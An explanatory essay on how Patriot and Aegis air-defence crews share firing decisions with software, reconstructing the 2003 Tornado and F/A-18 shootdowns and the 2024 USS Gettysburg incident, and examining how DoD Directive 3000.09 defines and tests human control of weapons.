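# Keeping human operators in control of air-defence weapon software, and testing that they are

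## How an air-defence crew and its software share the decision to fire

Air-defence systems detect aircraft and missiles with radar and shoot them down with missiles. In modern systems, software handles most of the steps between detection and launch. It keeps a record of each object in the air (a track), estimates what the object is and whose it is, ranks the threats and computes when to launch. The best-known American examples are the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. Both have human operators and modes in which the software fires unless an operator stops it. How much of the decision the operators hold depends on details that seem minor, such as how many seconds a target must stay on a list before the software launches a missile.

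A good deal of that detail is public for Patriot. Much of it comes from the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual that the Army restricted to government agencies until 1994, when it cleared the manual for general release. The manual covers the software of the mid-1980s, so some of the switches and screens it describes are probably no longer in use, but its order of events matches later accounts.

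### Who sits where

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. Only the cabin has people in it during an air battle. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) list three crew members in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications operator. Only the officer and the assistant operate the weapon, each at a separate console. One starts and watches engagements, and the other makes sure that nobody shoots a friendly aircraft. In the 1987 manual, the assistant, an enlisted soldier, presses the switch marked ENGAGE.

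A battalion controls up to six batteries from a similar cabin, called the information and coordination central. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army air-defence handbook, describes a tactical director and an assistant at its two consoles. A panel between the consoles shows the state of every battery. The director and assistant can order a battery to engage or to cease fire, and they settle conflicts over a track's identity. They can also change a battery's firing restrictions over the data link, and the battery's software accepts the change without approval from anyone in the battery.

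Each battery keeps its own queue of targets to shoot, but the battalion's equipment has no copy of that queue or its order, so the tactical director cannot look up what a battery will fire at next. Drzymala and colleagues say the battalion also has limited ability to affect individual batteries remotely.

Permission to fire can come from an even higher level of command. Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a personal account by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system. A battery could once fire in self-defence on its own authority, but the Air Force withdrew even that authority after Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. When Hawley wrote, the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

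### One track, from radar to intercept

The 1987 manual divides an engagement into nine steps: search, track, identification, engagement eligibility, threat assessment, prioritisation, launch decision, weapons assignment and kill assessment. When an aircraft flies into the radar's sector and the radar has a steady return, the software opens a track and reports it to the battalion. A computer there checks whether other batteries are already tracking the same object and sends back any identity it has on file. The crew can drop the track at this point, but the radar will probably find the aircraft again if it is still in the search area.

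The next two judgements are classification (whether the object is an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars) and identification (whose it is). The manual has little on classification but a lot on identification, which uses a points system. A track gains points for friendly behaviour, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and loses them for hostile behaviour, such as entering a prohibited zone or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the software adds up the points and labels the track a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. A valid coded reply to the radar's radio challenge overrides the score and immediately makes the track a "true friend". Operators can overrule most labels by hand, but the Army preferred to leave the routine ones to the software, which it considered faster and more consistent.

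The label and the firing restrictions in force, which the Army calls the weapons control status, then determine whether the software may fire at a track automatically. Friendly tracks are never eligible. Under "weapons free" the software may fire automatically at hostile and unknown tracks, and under "weapons tight" only at hostile ones. Under "weapons hold" it may not fire automatically at all, although an operator can still engage a hostile track manually.

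For an eligible track, the software works out whether it threatens anything on the battery's list of defended sites, and how long the battery has left:

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the site − flight time of the interceptor

If an aircraft is, say, 60 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, the battery has 40 seconds to launch. The software ranks the aircraft in a queue of targets, mostly by the importance of the site it threatens, and reorders the queue once a second. When the order changes, a target number blinks on the crew's screen, but the list there stays the same until the assistant presses a switch.

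In a final check just before launch, the software looks for a late change of identity or a cease-fire order and challenges the aircraft by radio once more. A "true friend" reply cancels the shot, and a reply in one of the less secure codes puts it on hold. If the radio equipment is out of order, the software skips the challenge and carries on.

After launch, the radar guides the interceptor. The last human option in Hawley's sequence is to abort the missile in flight. According to the manual, switching off the radar's transmissions also does this, but it destroys every missile the battery has in the air and loses every track. If the missile misses, the software returns the target for another engagement.

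### Two modes, one switch

Up to the queue, the two firing modes are the same. After that they differ mainly in what happens when nobody acts.

| Point in the engagement | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Queue of threats | The software recommends an order; an operator engages each target | The software works through the queue |
| Countdown beside each target | Time until the first good shot | Time until the software fires |
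| Terrain likely to hide the target before intercept | An operator can wait for a better shot | The software does not wait; an operator has to intervene |
| No one touches anything | No launch | Launch |
| Missile in flight | An operator can abort | An operator can abort |

The countdown on the operator's screen shows when the operator may fire in one mode and when the software will fire by itself in the other. An operator who has lost track of the mode may therefore think the decision to fire is still theirs when the software is about to fire.

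In automatic mode, the crew's chance to object depends on a setting the manual calls operator override time. It can be set from 0 to 30 seconds, and a target must stay in the queue for at least that long before the software may fire. A dash appears in front of the countdown when the override time is the only thing delaying a launch. If the setting is zero, the crew is not guaranteed any time to look at the target before the software fires.

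Hawley calls automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", meaning places where an operator can influence the software's engagement logic as it runs. Hawley probably means that operators have few ways to steer an engagement already under way. The manual describes many switches, but most of them set conditions in advance or stop something outright.

Public sources disagree about which mode a crew should normally use. In the 1987 manual, the U.S. Army named automatic as the preferred mode because it expected future air battles to be so intense. Hawley, who worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s, remembers that when the Army first fielded the system in January 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. Both accounts may be right, since the manual came three years after the fielding and Hawley also recalls a school of thought in the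 Army that had favoured automatic operation from early on.

### Safeguard and the ballistic missile

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that preceded it. Automatic mode was a much larger step. An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that they had adapted its logic from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic-missile system, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. This origin is plausible but undocumented, since it rests on one engineer's remark that Hawley published decades after Patriot's development.

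If this is right, it explains much of Patriot's difficulty with ordinary air threats. Safeguard was meant to intercept a nuclear first salvo at the edge of space. Once its operators had the go-ahead, the computer largely ran the battle, and almost any risk of error was tolerable there. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley's early studies found its algorithms too "brittle" for ordinary air threats because they coped badly with unusual or ambiguous cases, which are the ones that most need a person.

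Ballistic missiles, by contrast, fly so fast that the time to last launch is short from the beginning. The Army upgraded Patriot from 1988 to engage short-range ones, and crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley considers the details of such an engagement too complex and too quick for a person to take part in directly, especially when missiles arrive in a salvo. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, report that crews in both the 1991 and 2003 wars engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". There is also often no time to ask the Air Force for permission to fire.

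So a battery that faces aircraft and ballistic missiles at once has good reasons to want both modes. By 2003 there was a partial solution. Hawley mentions batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could reserve automatic fire for missiles. This depends heavily on correct classification, because if the software mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, the aircraft becomes a target for automatic fire.

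### In the loop, on the loop, and the Pentagon's categories

The standard terms for these arrangements are in-the-loop and on-the-loop control. Hawley defines in-the-loop control as people keeping selected key functions and making all or most of the decisions. In on-the-loop control, also called supervisory control, the system runs everything automatically while a person sets goals, monitors and steps in when necessary. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is in-the-loop, and its automatic mode is on-the-loop.

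The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up a finer scale with ten levels, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level one the computer offers no help, and at level ten it ignores the operator. Patriot's modes fit levels five and six. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At level six it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. A confused or overloaded crew is likely not to respond, in which case the computer would take no action at level five but would act at level six.

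The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritise potential targets, and may also time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if its design allows operators to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

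By these definitions, Patriot in semi-automatic mode is a semi-autonomous weapon. Switching to automatic mode makes the same radar, cabin and launchers an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The directive allows for this by referring to systems with "both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". The classification can even change from one shot to the next. In either mode, the battalion's operator can select a target and tell the software to have it engaged at the best moment, with no further human action. That shot looks semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, even if the software selects the next one by itself.

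Hawley uses "autonomy" differently, to mean that nobody can intervene, so he calls Patriot in automatic mode only "near-autonomous". This difference in definition may explain some disagreements about whether Patriot is an autonomous weapon. His more serious argument is that an automated system with badly trained operators is in effect fully automated, whatever its design permits. The Pentagon's category depends on what the design lets operators do, so a weapon could meet it on paper even if its crew would never notice when to step in.

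### Builds and procedures

A software build is a numbered release for a system already in service. Patriot's are called Post-Deployment Builds (PDBs). The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees and reports on operational tests, mentions user tests of PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7 before the main test of PDB-8. DOT&E describes PDB-8 as a version of both the hardware and the software, with improvements for newer threats and for telling friend from foe. A new build can shift control between the crew and the software without changing any switches. In the 1987 software, crews could choose between sets of identification points for peacetime, rising tension and war, but they could not change the values. If a new build deducted more points from a track for one kind of behaviour, the software might classify some tracks as hostile that it previously classified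 as unknown. Under weapons tight in automatic mode, it would then fire at those tracks instead of leaving the decision to a person.

Written procedures govern how the crew uses its software build. The Army calls these tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs, and publishes them separately from doctrine. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) contains the doctrine, a companion manual contains the procedures, and a classified manual describes the system's capabilities. Units also have their own standing procedures, which in 1987 determined which firing mode the operators selected. A change to a unit's procedures could therefore move a battery from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control without any change to the code. Other rules give people more control, for instance by setting the override time at 30 seconds instead of zero, or by keeping weapons on hold around the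 areas where friendly aircraft refuel. In 2003 the Air Force changed the rules to require its own approval for every shot, which took the decision away from both the software and the battery's crew.

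## Finding out how crews lost control in past shootdowns

After an air-defence crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, the armed forces investigate what happened and who was at fault. To work out whether people controlled the shot, investigators need a more detailed reconstruction of what the operators' screens showed, what the operators believed and what they could still have changed at each step between the first radar contact and the launch.

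Enough information is public to try to work out how crews lost control in three shootdowns: two by Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and one by the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea in December 2024. The record still has large gaps, because the American inquiry reports from 2003 are classified, apart from short summaries and extracts, and the Navy blacked out much of its report on the Gettysburg. Even who fired can be unclear at first. In March 2026, early reports attributed the loss of three F-15E fighters over Kuwait to air defences, and later ones attributed it to an error by a fighter pilot.

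### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry's findings.

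The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a track appeared with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, coming straight at them. The software's criteria for that class were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its airfield. The crew challenged the track by radio and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

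The radio challenge is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Coalition aircraft carried two relevant kinds of code, an encrypted one (Mode 4) and an unencrypted one (Mode 1). The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not answer its challenge. The board thought the most likely reason was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, and the board also counted this as a contributing factor. But if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, it probably would not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either.

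The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the track as friendly. The Tornado was following the published speed and height rules for its return, but the people who wrote those rules had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

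That left waiting as the crew's only useful option. The board believed that the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But a crew that believed the symbol thought a missile was heading for its own radar, so holding fire would have been risky. Training also pushed the crew towards firing. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and they had practised on generic threats, with little training on Iraqi ones or false alarms.

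American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board did not dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed eight contributory factors, and five of them concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The British list is more useful for preventing a repeat, because transponders fail from time to time and an explanation that stops at the transponder leaves Patriot's developers and trainers with nothing to fix.

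The Ministry of Defence does not name the firing mode in its summary, but it writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone deliberately decided to fire. If so, the crew had formal control of the shot and used it to approve a wrong classification.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before a launch. They could have switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode, but according to Hawley, the batteries stayed in automatic mode and put their launchers on standby. The software could still track, classify and queue targets, but no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

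On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on a summary that Central Command released. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also labelled its track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. All three groups of operators became "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same hostile missile because their reports agreed.

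The battalion's tactical director then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the software had already completed every earlier step, so only the launchers' standby status was preventing a shot. When the first launcher became ready, the software fired. The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In Hawley's account, there was no ballistic missile there, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

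In semi-automatic mode the same order would have been harmless, because the software would still have waited for an operator to authorise the engagement. The order's effect therefore depended on a switch in another cabin, and the director either did not know or did not remember under pressure which setting was in use. This was a failure of mode awareness, which means knowing which mode a system is in and what it will do next. The standby arrangement probably made the failure more likely, because operators saw that the automatic mode never fired while the launchers were on standby.

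The public accounts disagree on two important points. One is whether anyone decided to fire. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is right, someone there decided to fire at what they wrongly believed was a missile. In Hawley's account, nobody decided to fire.

The accounts also disagree about what the radar detected. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, which would mean the "missile" was never a real object. Central Command said operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) had also described the F/A-18 as misclassified (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it). Hawley's later account is more detailed, but it was published almost fourteen years after the event. It would also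 explain how operators at three stations could confuse a plane with a much faster missile, which Central Command did not explain. If interference produced the track, a second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because both radars may have had the same problem.

### The dispute over the reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after launch, when there was enough evidence to do so.

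Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by signs that stand out only once the outcome is known. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders and colleagues had encouraged them to believe the system was reliable. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation found soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles, though the released summary gave no details. This finding is hard to reconcile fully with the idea that the crews merely followed their training. Yet a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Senior officers may have rejected the board's recommendation, or the spokeswoman may have been describing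 a separate decision. Hawley does not say whether the director received the reprimand.

The evidence that the board considered sufficient is not public, so outsiders cannot settle whether the director should have aborted the missile. But the main failure seems to have been the earlier order to ready the launchers. Knowing one fact about the firing mode would have been enough to prevent that order. The abort was the last and shortest chance to intervene, and the director would have had to realise very quickly that three stations had agreed on something false.

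### From two incidents to a causal model

American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three people. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that Patriot units targeted a third coalition aircraft and let six more Iraqi missiles pass because of where the missiles were going to land.

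The Army called the fratricide rate of 18% unacceptable. This is the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft. It is a poor measure of the danger to any one aircraft, because it leaves out every friendly flight that Patriot crews correctly ignored. Eleven engagements are also too few for a dependable rate. The crews correctly engaged nine ballistic missiles and mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft.

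In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and wanted to know how to establish vigilance at the right time. He also wanted to understand how the air-defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, rather than have the incidents themselves investigated again, as several boards had already done. Hawley and colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train and operate. They called the work the Patriot Vigilance project, and Hawley presents the result as a chain of causes.

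The chain begins with what the team called "undisciplined automation". Engineers automated functions, and the Army adopted them, without properly considering how this would affect the crew. Operators were left with whatever the software could not handle. During design and testing, nobody paid much attention to what those tasks were, whether people could reasonably perform them, how to train for them, or how reliably the crew and software would make decisions together.

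The Army already had evidence of the next fault in the chain. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Later software upgrades did not fully correct this, and operator training, the published procedures and the units' own standing procedures did not mention it. This was critical for the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had a minute to act on a symbol on their screen and had never been taught that it could be wrong. Identification had a similar history. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's director of operational testing, told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems when air-defence systems tried to tell friend from foe.

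The culture around Patriot made the fault more dangerous. After the system's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, its users accepted the developers' lack of urgency about classification errors, and operators went on believing that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley recalls that the 1991 war produced anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode, but no shootdowns.

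Training did not correct the belief. Units taught the air battle much as they taught soldiers to set up the equipment, as a routine to master, and evaluated crews on how well they performed it. Crews who were good at drills thought they were ready for combat. The Army's board criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" trained to so limited a standard. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the cabins of both the battery and the battalion. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced crews' experience and training after the 1991 war.

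The last cause in the chain was automation bias, as operators monitored the system poorly and accepted its recommendations without enough checking. Hawley warns against blaming them too much, because software engineers, trainers, procedure writers and commanders had created the earlier causes over many years. The team therefore made recommendations about the operators' role and the crews' expertise.

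The model is a qualitative account that its designers assembled after the shootdowns, and it is open to the same charge of hindsight that Hawley makes against the Army's board. Every cause in it was also present in the nine engagements that went well. It gives little weight to bad luck and broken equipment, such as the Tornado's silent transponder or the communications gear still in transit, partly because of what Vane asked for.

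An earlier prediction and similar conclusions from other inquiries support it. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 about the risks of automating air-defence command, and one of the Army's lead technical investigators told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war. The paper was written eleven years before the war, so it owed nothing to hindsight, but it was not published at the time, and the investigator's remark comes to us through Hawley. The British board criticised the same habit of trusting the system, although it had exchanged information with the American investigators and so was not fully independent. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor combat identification and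 the failure to combine Patriot's data with other sensors, two factors that play only a small part in the Vigilance model.

### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg was the air-defence command ship for the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, it fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile reached them, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the group.

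The Gettysburg's problems began well before the night of the shooting. Early in the deployment, according to Business Insider, the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the system the ship used to exchange tracks and identities with other units. The ship had also practised little with the rest of the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, and that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. It had returned to the Red Sea three or four days before the shooting.

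The crew should have been able to identify friendly aircraft using the IFF system and Link 16, a data link over which aircraft and ships automatically report their position and identity, but both had been failing. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that members of the watch described several intermittent IFF faults to investigators: old data stayed on the screen, encrypted replies did not appear, and the IFF data did not match tracks from the ship's other networks. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly over the preceding days, and on the evening itself was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times.

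The crew had little else to rely on. The Gettysburg had not helped plan that night's strikes on Yemen, and members of its combat information centre, the room where the crew runs the air battle, did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the group. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

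Several further problems coincided as the jets came back. A helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, so the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar on the group's airborne early-warning plane was also faulty. The watch in the combat information centre had just changed, and the Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. They saw the returning jets as unknown contacts. Observers on the ship also believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

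A missing reply means almost nothing when IFF is broken, but an operator who believes IFF is working will treat it as a sign that the contact may be hostile. The new watch did not learn at handover that IFF was broken, which was the fact it most needed to interpret its screens.

The investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the contacts as friendly, and concluded that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly markings on what the crew had labelled a missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the strike group,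 did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have prevented the second shot.

### What the Navy blamed

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a public statement from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly enough to stop someone else's mistake. The statement does not mention the IFF system, Link 16 or any software.

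Senior officers were franker about the equipment when they spoke to reporters. One told The War Zone that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board", and another said more than $55 million had been spent on Aegis repairs since the incident. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That criticism is only partly fair, because the watch on duty did not know the technology had failed.

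The investigators blamed the captain most, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it against the "totality of information available" to him, though they also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The Army's board used much the same standard in 2003 when it said that there was enough evidence to abort. The same objection applies here, because information can be available somewhere on a ship without reaching the person who gives the order. But the Navy's case is stronger than the Army's, because it covers more than a few seconds of judgement. The investigators also found that the captain could have known beforehand about the faulty equipment and the poorly practised crew, and could have done something about both.

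Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, warned before the investigation was complete that the Navy would settle on a single "sacrificial captain". In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Eyer cited unnamed people with knowledge of the incident, who said that one operator had received a valid encrypted IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. They said another operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the ship's computer system. Eyer also wrote that the ship had received software with known faults that nobody had told the crew about, and that the faults delayed IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic-warfare messages.

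The Navy's later findings support Eyer's account of the IFF and Link 16 faults and of when the helicopter landed. His claims that two operators had identified the aircraft correctly, and that there were undisclosed faults, still depend on his sources. If those claims are right, the crew had the correct identification but the software failed to pass it on.

Some responsibility extended beyond the captain. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in the region, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. The Navy says it took action against those involved but has not published what it did. Accounts of the captain's departure in January 2025 differ, and some describe it as the end of a normal two-year tour.

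### A wrong classification and a degraded picture

In the 2003 shootdowns, the error began in Patriot's software. The operators accepted the label it had put on a track, and in the F/A-18's case they may not even have meant to fire. On the Gettysburg, the contacts were unknown until the crew decided that they were cruise missiles, and the captain decided to shoot. Automation bias explains much of the Patriot failure but less of the Gettysburg's, where the crew wrongly trusted the equipment to show any friendly aircraft.

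The difference affects which safeguards would have helped. If Hawley's account of the order is right, semi-automatic mode would probably have saved the F/A-18 over Iraq. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because its attackers seem to have approved the shot themselves. It could not have helped on the Gettysburg, where a person was already making the decision.

A final electronic check did not help either. Eyer describes an Aegis safeguard that, much like Patriot's last radio challenge before launch, blocks a shot at any target that returns a valid encrypted reply. Such a check protects only aircraft whose replies get through. The Tornado sent none, and the Gettysburg's equipment did not reliably display the ones it received. Each crew took the silence as evidence about the aircraft because nothing on the console indicated that a fault might have caused it.

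## Writing human control as a requirement that can be tested

Armed forces often promise to keep a weapon under "positive human control". Hawley objects that nobody clearly defined the phrase for Patriot, and that in practice it can mean only that a person is sitting at the console. All the crews in the three shootdowns met that standard. Testers need a requirement that a crew and its software could fail, so that they can find out before a shootdown that the crew lacks control.

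US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target and sets out duties for the people who design, test and operate them.

### What the directive requires

The central requirement of the Department of Defense directive is that the designs of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary lists 17 terms, including "operator" and "fielding", but not this phrase.

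The phrase requires a design to let people exercise judgement, but nobody has to do so on each shot. A commander can also make the judgement hours earlier. An officer who puts a Patriot battery in automatic mode with an override time of zero has arguably exercised judgement over every launch that follows.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the version before 2023, pointed out that the policy did not require a "human in the loop" and never used the phrase. The 2023 text does not use it either. Yet according to a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with a policy that defines weapons able to select targets without an operator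 and sets out how they are approved.

The supporting duties are more specific and also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The armed services must verify and validate hardware and software, which roughly means checking that a system meets its specification and does the job people need it for. They must also run realistic tests during development and with operational crews. The goal is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, though the department gives no figure for sufficient confidence. The weapon should also finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator.

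The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. It must also give feedback on the system's status, and operators need clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. A display that fully met this standard would have warned the tactical director near Karbala that the first launcher to become ready would fire. The Gettysburg's consoles would have failed the requirement for status feedback, because the new watch could not tell from them that IFF was failing.

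Each service must also write procedures, certify that its operators are trained to exercise judgement, and periodically review both. Operators and commanders should understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked this understanding of Patriot's classifications.

The directive's definition of failure includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications, as well as coding errors and enemy jamming. A crew's mistaken approval of a bad recommendation therefore counts as a failure of the weapon system, which makes it harder for a service to blame only the operator. But the department asks only that unintended engagements fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It explicitly rules out minimizing risk by never firing, and it does not say what level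 is acceptable.

After the initial operational test, the services must test any change to the system to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. DOT&E can require additional tests of each new or revised "operating state" (the system's status at a given moment). If a change affects how the system moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

Some changes that matter greatly to a crew could still be made without retesting. New values in Patriot's identification points would alter which tracks the software may fire at, but they would not obviously create a new operating state, and a programme office might not regard a table of points as a critical safety feature. The decision in 2003 to leave batteries in automatic mode with their launchers on standby apparently involved no software change. Such cases fall under the directive's more general rule that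 commanders must use a weapon consistently with its design, testing, training and procedures.

### Why most air defence escapes senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes count as autonomous under this requirement, and that rule alone would be enough to cover Patriot.

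The department then exempts several groups of weapons. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend installations, ships or vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The targets must be materiel, meaning equipment, not people. A Patriot battery guarding an airbase against ballistic missiles fits this description, and so does an Aegis cruiser defending itself. Military usage normally counts aircraft as materiel, so the exemption probably extends to shots at crewed aircraft, though the directive does not state this explicitly.

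Weapons with only semi-autonomous modes, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles from attack, and some non-lethal weapons are also exempt. For anything else, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

Exempt weapons must still meet all the requirements for design, testing, interfaces and training, but they skip a check by people outside the service that wants the weapon. In that check, a review before fielding, the three officials must verify that the interface, procedures and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgement. For an exempt weapon, the directive requires a document explaining why the exemption applies, but no senior official has to confirm that demonstration. The closest substitute is DOT&E, which judges whether the testing of systems under its oversight gives enough confidence that failures are rare and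 limited.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because supervised defensive weapons are old and familiar, and a ship under missile attack cannot do without them. But all three shootdowns involved this type of weapon, and none of them happened because the system was too new for anyone to understand.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The first version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) lasted a decade with only administrative changes. When the Pentagon replaced it, Garamone (2023) wrote in an official news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core "remains unchanged".

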